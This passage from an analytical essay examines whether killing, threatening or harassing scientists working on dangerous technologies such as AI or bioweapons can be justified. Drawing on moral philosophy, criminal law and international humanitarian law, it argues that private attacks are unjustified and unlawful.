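Those who would justify killing the biologist need not claim that the biologist has lost any rights. Lazar (2016) explains in *Notes to War* that philosophers increasingly use lesser-evil justification, in which an act overrides someone's rights to prevent something much worse. This is the best argument for killing a scientist because it doesn't depend on guilt, so doubts about what the scientist knew or intended do not defeat it. Someone who believes that a technology could kill everyone may think the argument also applies to the scientists developing it.

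But the argument is convincing in this example because the guard knows that the harm is nearly certain, that the shot will prevent it, and that there is no gentler way to stop the release and no time to ask anyone else. An attack meant to slow a whole field is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

The harm must be nearly certain, or the argument would justify killing on almost any suspicion. About eight billion people are alive, so killing one person for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone else would save about eight lives on average. The same reasoning could justify killing people on opposite sides of a dispute, such as a researcher who might cause an AI disaster and a campaigner who might delay the work that would prevent one.

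The killing must also be effective. As with attacks on a rival's bomb programme, higher stakes don't justify it if it is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, for instance by putting less careful people in charge. If it is unclear which is more likely, the number of lives at risk doesn't settle whether the killing is justified.

Evidence that a field can replace its members matters most here. If the biologist's colleagues would release the same germ next month, shooting the biologist saves nobody unless someone uses that month to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments ban it, makes this point about AI in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He writes that if the person about to make the next discovery died by accident, somebody else would find a different piece of the puzzle a few months later. He compares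 violence by desperate people to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however certain the parent was about the cancer.

Replaceability also makes it harder to show that a killing is necessary. If an attacker can gain only a short delay, the killing should be compared with other ways of gaining one, such as paying people to do other work or getting their employer to agree to a brief pause. Replaceability also tends to increase the number of victims. In an article republished by Georgia Tech, Jordan and Whitlark describe the scientists killed in June 2025 as potential successors to Fakhrizadeh. An attacker who kills a leader and then the likely successors has to justify each death, and later successors have usually contributed less.

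If the evidence is wrong and one scientist really is essential, killing that person would be more effective but would violate their rights just as much. Suppose two scientists do the same work with the same knowledge and intentions, but only one has trained a deputy. The other is harder to replace but no guiltier. If being hard to replace made killing someone permissible, a scientist could lose their right to life because a colleague retired. The attacker would still have to show that the technology's harm was nearly certain and that no less harmful means could prevent it.

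The requirement of legitimate authority is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists it among the traditional conditions for going to war, along with a just cause, a reasonable prospect of success and several others, but treats only necessity and proportionality as indispensable. The guard, for example, surely needn't wait for a court. But when a danger is years away, there is time to go to the police, a court or a legislature, and a private attacker denies them the chance to find a mistake in the reasoning.

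Yudkowsky defends this requirement even though he wants governments to enforce a ban on superhuman AI, by force if necessary. He thinks lawful force should come from a few known sources, under rules that people can learn and obey, so that they can avoid it. People can't avoid private attackers this way. One reader objected that governments can also be capricious, and that the English Parliament was right to fight Charles I because he was breaking the rules himself. This is a fair objection to trusting every state, but Parliament claimed to act for a nation, under laws it could cite, and an individual who attacks a scientist can't make a similar claim.

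### Twenty people who could act alone

Even people who reason carefully and want only the common good will sometimes be wrong. When any one of them can act without the others, the person who most overrates an action's benefit tends to be the one who takes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

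Suppose that an attack would be unjustified, and that 20 people are each able to carry it out. Each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it justified. If *p* is the chance of error and *N* the number of people, the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Although each person is right 95 percent of the time, the attack is more likely than not to happen. To reduce the group's risk to 5 percent, each person's chance of error would have to be about 0.26 percent. The risk is higher in larger groups. With 1,000 people, an error rate of one in a thousand gives a 63 percent chance that somebody acts.

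The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that every other participant thought the winning price too high. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. In Bostrom and his colleagues' model, someone deciding alone should act whenever the benefit looks greater than zero. When four people could act and can't consult one another, each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

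A would-be attacker can also learn from the fact that nobody else has acted. Suppose each of the 20 people would recognise a justified attack half the time, and would mistake an unjustified one for it 5 percent of the time. If one person thinks the attack is justified and the other 19 don't, the odds that it is unjustified rise by a factor of about 20,000:

(0.05 × 0.95¹⁹) / (0.5 × 0.5¹⁹) ≈ 20,000

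These numbers depend on people judging independently, and members of one movement often read the same arguments. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong may be lower than 64 percent, but their agreement is also much weaker evidence that they are right. People may also refrain because they are afraid of prison, in which case their inaction is weak evidence of what they think. A potential attacker could find out by asking them, but a plan to kill somebody is very hard to discuss openly, so secrecy prevents the conversation most likely to correct a mistaken judgment.

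Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should reduce their likelihood of doing so enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They can share their evidence, lower their own estimates, or leave the decision to a vote or an existing law. Letting an arbitrarily chosen person decide, such as the tallest, would also remove the bias, but it wouldn't improve that person's judgment. The biologists who paused their genetic research in 1974 used a better method. They waited until they could meet and agree on rules.

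The unilateralist's curse also applies to states. If several governments could attack a foreign laboratory, the one most alarmed by it is the most likely to do so. A national law that leaves the decision to each government does not help.

The most serious objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such defiance has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and his colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider group, including the public, might have voted for the leak. They concede that defiance may have done good on balance, because people used to be too deferential.

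These arguments do little to justify attacking a scientist. Ellsberg gave the public information and let it decide what to do, whereas someone who kills a scientist takes that decision away from everyone else and cannot reverse the act if the majority turns out to have been right.

### Rules for people who may be wrong

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to feel they were serving their group when they were really serving themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, feeling sure that a murder would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. He recommends a rule that forbids murder even when it seems to be for the good of the group.

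The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the rule doesn't depend on it, because people often misjudge such cases. General Groves was wrong about Heisenberg, and Isser Harel was apparently wrong about Egypt's rockets, even though both had intelligence services to advise them.

Yudkowsky sees such rules as a precaution that imperfect people should take because of the results, and does not think they are right in themselves. He says a mind with well-calibrated estimates and no tendency to be corrupted by power might be right to kill one person to save five, and he thinks it would be evasive for people to refuse to consider such cases.

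Rule consequentialists reach a similar conclusion by another route. They judge an act by whether it follows the set of rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. A rule that let people kill scientists whose work they sincerely believed to be catastrophic would permit killings by opponents of vaccines, nuclear power and animal research as well as by people worried about AI, so nobody who did pioneering work could feel safe.

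Critics of such theories say that it makes no sense to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. Defenders reply that a person tempted to break a rule is badly placed to know whether breaking it would do more good. A driver may be sure that a red light is pointless at an empty junction, but we would not want drivers to decide for themselves when to obey red lights.

A critic could instead propose a narrow exception for cases of near certainty, which is harder to answer. Suppose only one in 1,000 people who feel certain they have found such a case is right. The exception would lead to 999 wrongful killings, but if the other killing saved a million lives, a simple count would still favour the exception.

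The only harm that count includes is the victims' own deaths. Some of the 999 might have been working to prevent the same catastrophe, and the killings could discredit people with a lawful plan to avert it. The critic must also assume that one killing could save a million people, which is least plausible in a field with many other researchers. A rule consequentialist could accept an exception for the guard, who can see the harm about to happen, without allowing one for a person who has only a forecast. Someone who believes in rights would object that each of the 999 would have been wronged even if the killings had saved more lives than they took.

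### Threats, harassment and pressure on families

Most people who have tried to intimidate scientists did not kill anyone. Many of the objections to killing scientists also apply to threats and harassment, even though these do less harm and so may seem easier to justify.

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers in 1969. Roughly, accepting an offer leaves a person better off than they would otherwise have been, while refusing to comply with a threat leaves them worse off. Paying a weapons scientist to study vaccines is an offer. Telling the same scientist to resign or lose a hand is a threat, and it is wrong even if the speaker would never carry it out, because it forces the scientist to choose under fear of an injury nobody has a right to inflict.

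Not all pressure is wrong, since governments routinely threaten lawbreakers with fines or prison. Garren's view that even economic sanctions between states are wrong unless an attack has happened or is imminent seems too strict. A person who has not done enough to be liable to death might still be liable to a lesser harm, such as losing access to secret data. The lesser harm must still be necessary and proportionate, and the person should be able to learn the rule, contest the decision and have it reversed if it was mistaken. Anonymous threats give their target no way to appeal. Gang Chen, by contrast, could contest the charges against him, and prosecutors eventually dropped them, though his laboratory had already closed.

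Critics may write to a researcher, publish objections to the work, protest outside a company or refuse to collaborate. These acts can be unpleasant for the researcher, as Edward Teller found when colleagues shunned him, but everyone has some freedom to choose whom to work with. Pressure becomes harassment when critics follow a researcher, gather outside the researcher's home at night or keep making contact after being asked to stop. Even if each call or visit is legal, a hundred of them can make a person afraid to go outside. When many campaigners share out these acts, each may feel that they have done very little.

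Pressure on families is harder to defend than pressure on scientists. A relative has usually done nothing to become liable to harm, so threatening one uses an innocent person to control somebody else. In 1963, Swiss police arrested an Israeli agent and his accomplice, who had threatened a rocket engineer's daughter. In 2006, a primate researcher in Los Angeles gave up his work, fearing for his family. Such threats can succeed where arguments fail because scientists love their families, but that success is no evidence that the research was wrong. The scientist may still believe in it and leave it to a colleague who has no family to threaten.

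## What the law says about harming or coercing scientists

A private person who kills, injures or threatens a scientist commits a crime, however dangerous the scientist's work is. Governments may use force in self-defence and in war and can restrict research by law, but some have claimed powers that the law does not give them.

### Why a private attacker has no defence

Deliberately killing a scientist is murder, and wanting to slow a technology doesn't reduce the charge. That motive may make a conviction easier, because it helps prove the killer planned the act.

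Criminal law also covers people who never touch anyone. In California, home to several leading AI companies, it is a crime to threaten someone with death or serious injury if the speaker wants the victim to take the threat seriously and it causes lasting, reasonable fear, even if the speaker doesn't intend to carry it out. Stalking means repeatedly following or harassing a person and making a credible threat against them or their close family. A conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime and one step towards it by any member, so people can be guilty of planning an attack that never took place. Federal law also forbids people in the United States to conspire to murder, kidnap or maim someone abroad.

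The US Constitution protects the abstract claim that violence would be justified, unless the speaker means to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. It does not protect threats against particular people. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled six to five that anti-abortion campaigners had threatened doctors by naming them on posters that resembled wanted notices. The posters contained no explicit threat, but three doctors had been killed after similar posters about them appeared.

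Someone who attacks a scientist to prevent a catastrophe might plead necessity, which excuses a crime that prevents a greater harm, or defence of others, which permits force against an attacker. American courts generally accept these defences only if the danger was imminent and the defendant had no lawful way to avert it. English courts have generally rejected necessity as a defence to murder since 1884, when they convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy to survive.

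In *State v. Roeder* (2014), the Kansas Supreme Court considered the case of Scott Roeder, who murdered the Wichita doctor George Tiller in 2009 and thought he was saving many lives. Roeder testified that he had focused on Tiller because Tiller was one of only three doctors in the country who performed late abortions. He believed that unborn children would otherwise die 22 hours later, when Tiller's next appointments were due, and that the legal process had failed because a jury had acquitted Tiller of 19 misdemeanours earlier that year.

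The court rejected both defences. Kansas allows deadly force only against imminent unlawful force, and Tiller was using no force in the church where Roeder killed him. Abortion was also legal, so there was no unlawful force to stop. The court held that necessity could never excuse the premeditated murder of a doctor to prevent future abortions, however Kansas might define that defence.

Roeder had also asked the trial judge to let the jury consider manslaughter. Kansas treats an intentional killing as manslaughter if the killer honestly but unreasonably believed in circumstances that would have justified it. A man who wrongly thinks another is drawing a gun may qualify, because a real gun would have justified shooting. Roeder did not qualify, because the next day's appointments would not have justified a killing even if he was right about them. If he did qualify, the court reasoned, an opponent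 of the death penalty could claim the same leniency for killing a prison warden. The court cited a California ruling that fear of future harm is not enough, "no matter how great the likelihood of the harm".

Anyone who attacked an AI researcher or a virologist to prevent a catastrophe would face the same two problems in claiming a legal defence. The research is usually legal, and the feared catastrophe is usually years away and depends on decisions other people have yet to make. The danger must be imminent, however many lives are at stake and however hard the scientist would be to replace. A guard who shot a biologist to stop the immediate release of a deadly germ might well have a defence, but only because the danger was imminent.

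Fear of AI did not excuse even a peaceful blockade in one San Francisco case. In February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that one of them planned to plead necessity and had tried to call Sam Altman as a witness. A jury convicted her in 2026 of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences. According to ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), the jurors did not accept that her fear of AI justified breaking the law, and she received 14 days in jail.

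Lawyers for the man accused of attacking Altman's home have pointed to acute psychosis, but such a defence concerns the defendant's state of mind and does not imply that an attack was justified.

### What states may do in peacetime

A government's order does not make a killing abroad lawful. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization.

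A state violates another state's sovereignty if it exercises its powers on that state's territory without consent, so abducting a scientist there is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt. After Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation, although few people doubted that he should stand trial.

Agents who kill in peacetime also break local criminal law. In 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand, killing a photographer. Two of the agents pleaded guilty to manslaughter and were sentenced to ten years each, but after a deal between the two governments, both were back in France within three years.

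In *One man's martyr is another man's malignant nuclear missile designer*, published on Völkerrechtsblog, Henning Büttner applied international law to the 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, assuming for the sake of argument that a foreign state was responsible. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily, but it covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and Fakhrizadeh was in Iran.

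The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted jurisdiction narrowly under its own convention. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, considers people abroad to be within a state's jurisdiction if the state foreseeably affects their right to life. Büttner prefers the wider view and cites a British court that called killing "the ultimate exercise of physical control" over someone. Under the narrow view, agents who arrested a scientist abroad would have to respect his rights, but agents who killed him from a distance might not.

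A killing is not arbitrary if it is strictly necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. Büttner thinks Fakhrizadeh's killing probably violated the right to life. Even if Iran had a weapons programme and Fakhrizadeh ran it, Büttner saw no sign that Iran was close to completing a weapon.

Büttner also thinks the killing broke the UN Charter's ban on force. Some lawyers say that killing one person is too small an act to count as force between states. Büttner replies that the attackers probably wanted to change Iran's scientific policy for years to come, which made the state itself their target. He accepts that a state may strike first in self-defence, but only when the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", a test the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote in 1841. Büttner thinks even possessing a bomb would not meet that test.

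Büttner doubts that a single killing was grave enough to be an armed attack. If it was not, the law allowed Iran to respond with peaceful countermeasures but not with a killing of its own.

Critics of such a strict rule say that a state that waits until a nuclear attack is imminent may act too late. This is a serious worry, but every government, including Iran's, could invoke a looser rule.

Fakhrizadeh's military rank, which some defenders of the killing emphasize, would matter only during an armed conflict, when soldiers are lawful targets. Büttner agrees with Agnes Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, that there was no such conflict in November 2020.

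Kevin Jon Heller's *Is Killing Iranian Nuclear Scientists Terrorism?* (Opinio Juris, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about the earlier killings. Heller assumed for the sake of argument that Israel's Mossad was responsible, and argued that the attacks were terrorism under a UN convention on bombings in public places, which applies whether or not the attacker wants to frighten the public. The convention exempts some acts by military forces, but Mossad is a civilian agency. One reader objected that it made no sense for whether an attack counts as terrorism to depend on the weapon and on which agency used it.

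Heller's other argument does not depend on that convention. Experts estimated that Iran was at least two years from being able to produce a weapon, so he thought the scientists posed no imminent threat in peacetime and would have kept their protection as civilians in wartime.

The United States has had its own ban on assassination since 1976, when President Ford introduced it. The current version, Executive Order 12333 of 1981, forbids anyone acting for the US government from engaging in assassination or conspiring to do so. The order does not define assassination, but in 1989 the US Army lawyer Hays Parks concluded in an official memorandum that the ban does not cover killing lawful targets in war or acting in self-defence. The ban would still cover killing a civilian scientist in peacetime if there were no claim of self-defence. However, it binds only the US government, and a president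 can change it without Congress's approval.

### When a scientist may be a target in war

International humanitarian law governs armed conflict. Under its principle of distinction, armies may attack combatants and military objectives, such as arms factories, but must not target civilians. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a combatant, and the enemy may attack them at any time, whatever their duties, unless they are wounded, have been captured or have surrendered. A civilian who works alongside them keeps civilian protection.

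These rules bind both sides equally. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* argues that the United States and Israel violated the UN Charter by attacking Iran in February 2026. AFP's *Trump's Iran war violates international law, experts say* (2026) quotes legal experts who said the dangers Washington cited did not justify the war. But an attack is not a war crime just because the war is illegal, and a state with a good reason to fight still may not target civilians.

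Israel killed several scientists in the first hours of the June 2025 war, so it matters when the law of armed conflict began to apply. In the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025), Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, notes that some scholars think the attack that starts an armed conflict is not itself subject to this law, but he thinks it is. If he is wrong, and no earlier conflict was still under way, the stricter peacetime rules would presumably apply to the opening strikes.

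Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaties don't define direct participation, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consulted experts for five years. The experts could not agree on several points, and the ICRC published its own guidance in 2009. The guidance is not binding, but lawyers usually start from it. It sets three tests, and a civilian physicist designing a warhead for a country at war would lose protection only if that work met all three.

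An act meets the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects, even if the harm has not happened yet. The physicist's work probably meets this threshold. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy who took part in the consultations, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that merely possessing a nuclear weapon would change how an enemy could fight.

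Direct causation is much harder to establish. The ICRC requires the act to cause the harm in one step or to be an integral part of a specific military operation that does. Someone who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part in hostilities, but someone who drives it from the factory to a port does not. The physicist is more like the second driver, because other people must still build the warhead, order its use and deliver it.

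Under the ICRC's guidance, a scientist does not lose any protection merely by being hard to replace. An act can be indispensable to the harm and still count as indirect participation in hostilities, as weapons production does. One of several lookouts in an ambush, however, participates directly even if the attack would have succeeded without them.

An act has a belligerent nexus if its purpose is to help one side by harming the other. Schmitt and the ICRC both consider the purpose of the work rather than the worker's feelings, so a physicist whom the government had forced to design the warhead would still meet this test. Someone wholly unaware of their part in the hostilities would not. In Schmitt's view, a researcher whose general work merely proved useful to a weapons programme would not meet it either.

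| Civilian scientist | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Open to attack under the ICRC's guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university physicist whose published work helps a weapons team | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| A physicist who designs a warhead for a country at war | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| A physicist who helps a military unit prepare a weapon for a planned strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, during that work |

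A physicist who loses protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities regains it when that participation ends. Lawyers disagree about when that is, especially for people who take part repeatedly, but an attack on a scientist asleep at home is harder to defend than an attack on a scientist at a launch site. The attacker must also take precautions to spare family and neighbours, and must not go ahead if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage.

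The same limits apply when an army bombs a weapons laboratory that is a military objective, and the army must try to spare the civilian staff.

### The dispute over weapons scientists

The ICRC's guidance lists scientific research and design as examples of indirect participation. But according to a footnote, some of the experts had doubts about extreme cases in which a civilian's expertise was "of very exceptional and potentially decisive value" to the outcome of a war, as with nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

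Lawyers disagree about how much support these doubts had. Zwanenburg quotes the record of a 2006 meeting at which several participants insisted that nuclear weapons experts, however valuable, had kept their protection since the Second World War. According to the record, one participant raised the doubt. Schmitt recalls that the idea found "a fair degree of traction".

An exception for such people would apply only where one civilian's knowledge might decide a war, which would be a case of key-person dependence. Zwanenburg suggests that no scientist today contributes as much as Oppenheimer did. An attacker would also need to establish the person's importance beforehand, which American officials failed to do with Heisenberg.

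Parks would have allowed attacks on many more people. He distinguished the military effort from the general war effort, and thought civilians who worked directly on the military effort, such as wartime radar and rocket scientists, were "far more combatants than civilians". To identify such people, he suggested asking whether a government had excused them from military service because their civilian jobs were more useful to the war. This test is far too broad, since wartime Britain also kept coal miners and farm workers out of the army. Parks accepted that states which had joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions owed such civilians more protection. Israel, Iran and the United States have not joined it, though most lawyers think its main rules on targeting bind them as customary law.

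Schmitt's test for direct participation is how critical an act is to the use of force against the enemy. He compares nuclear scientists with people who assemble roadside bombs. The ICRC treats assembly as indirect participation, but experts with military experience rejected that view because insurgents often made the bombs shortly before using them nearby. When in doubt, Schmitt would treat civilians as direct participants, which he thinks protects the population as a whole by encouraging people to stay away from the fighting.

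He said he lacked the facts to judge the June 2025 killings but, based on public information, leaned towards thinking they were lawful. He assumed that the scientists were important to the rapid development of a weapon, and he cited media reports that Iran could have produced one within weeks. His assumption was wrong if American intelligence agencies were right that Iran was not actively trying to build a bomb. His comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a roadside bomb is ready to use soon after assembly, while a warhead design may need years of work by other people.

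Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann take the opposite view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025). They could not confirm that any of the scientists killed in June 2025 belonged to the armed forces, so they treat the scientists as civilians and call the deliberate killing of civilian scientists a war crime. They describe the American position, which counts scientists in key weapons posts as possible targets, as a minority view. But they think Iran's enrichment plants were probably lawful targets, and that scientists' deaths there could be lawful if they were incidental and not excessive.

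Zwanenburg also thinks the killings appear to have broken the law. *Targeted Killing of Iranian Scientists During the 2025 Twelve-Day Armed Conflict* (2026), by two legal scholars in Iran, argues that they were war crimes. It stresses that families died in residential areas without effective warning, and suggests that Iran accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over the killings. The article is openly partisan, referring to Israel's "terrorist army", but it interprets the ICRC's tests in the usual way.

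Israel's military said that all the scientists it killed had been key to developing Iranian nuclear weapons. JUSTICE (2026), a law journal, argues that some were military scientists and therefore combatants. Others, it says, were civilians in a defence ministry organisation who were using "exceptional, necessary expertise" to enable Iran to deploy nuclear weapons against Israel, with a pivotal effect on the conflict. This wording closely matches the extreme case in the ICRC's footnote.

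Outsiders can't check most of these claims. If a scientist was a serving soldier, Israel's argument is sound. For the civilians, it depends on accepting an exception that the ICRC recorded as a doubt, and on evidence that each person was doing such work at the time, because past weapons work is not enough. Just Security's contributors note that former and future leaders are not lawful targets unless they take part in the current conflict. By the same reasoning, a state may not kill a civilian scientist merely because they are likely to succeed someone else.

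A wider rule would also expose people on the attackers' own side. On 31 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets" and advised their employees to leave immediately. In *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon examines the threat through the example of Palantir, a data company whose software had reportedly helped American forces find targets in Iran. Keskin Kalyon concludes that most Palantir staff keep their protection from attack, including engineers who work on its general AI systems. Those who operate the software as part of the campaign may lose that protection while they do so, even if they don't know which strikes will follow.

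Keskin Kalyon warns that under Schmitt's test, any specialist with critical expertise at a firm vital to a state's targeting could become a target. The law applies equally to both sides, so a government that uses such a test to justify killing a physicist in Tehran can hardly object when an enemy uses it to justify killing an engineer in California.

### Restrictions that states may lawfully impose

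States can lawfully do a great deal, short of violence, to stop scientists from working on something. Human rights treaties allow many restrictions that are provided for by law, serve an accepted purpose such as national security, and go no further than necessary. Threats of violence and pressure on a scientist's family can't meet these conditions.

**Freedom of movement** covers the right to leave any country, including one's own. The covenant on civil and political rights lets states limit this right for national security, but the Human Rights Committee says they may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. In 2006, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing for years to give a passport to a former rocket engineer who wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The government had relied on his past access to secrets without showing that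 the ban was still necessary.

On that reasoning, China's reported travel limits on AI staff would need a specific justification for each person. But China has signed but never ratified the covenant, so the staff could not rely on it in the same way. A state has much more freedom to keep foreign scientists out, because foreigners have no general right to enter.

**Due process** means that a person can learn the case against them and answer it. The process required depends on what the person stands to lose. Detention needs a legal basis and prompt access to a judge, but a government may withdraw access to secret information much more freely. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a security clearance.

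Even so, in 1959 the same court sided with an aeronautical engineer who had lost his security clearance, and therefore his job, because of statements by informants he could not question. It found that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 by giving contractors' employees a right to a hearing. Equal treatment also matters, so a government may investigate a scientist for hiding foreign funding but not because of the scientist's ancestry.

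**Sanctions** can freeze a scientist's money and stop them from travelling without a criminal conviction, so the main safeguard is the chance to contest being listed. In 2008, the European Union's highest court annulled sanctions on a Saudi businessman because he could not see or challenge the evidence against him. In 2014, another EU court annulled sanctions on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran because the listing was unsupported. The EU listed the university again for different reasons, and the court upheld that decision in 2016.

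The UN offers weaker protection to people it sanctions. Its independent ombudsperson reviews only the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list, so people sanctioned over nuclear programmes must appeal to a committee of states.

**The right to take part in science** comes from the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose members promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China has ratified the covenant, but the United States has only signed it. States may limit the right by law for the general welfare, and the right does not include making weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to ban the development of biological weapons on their territory, and in the United States developing them can lead to life in prison.

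A government may also require licences for dangerous experiments, control exports of sensitive knowledge or suspend a type of research, provided the rule is clear and proportionate and people can challenge it in court. Because such a rule applies to the work and not to named individuals, it binds whoever replaces a scientist who leaves.
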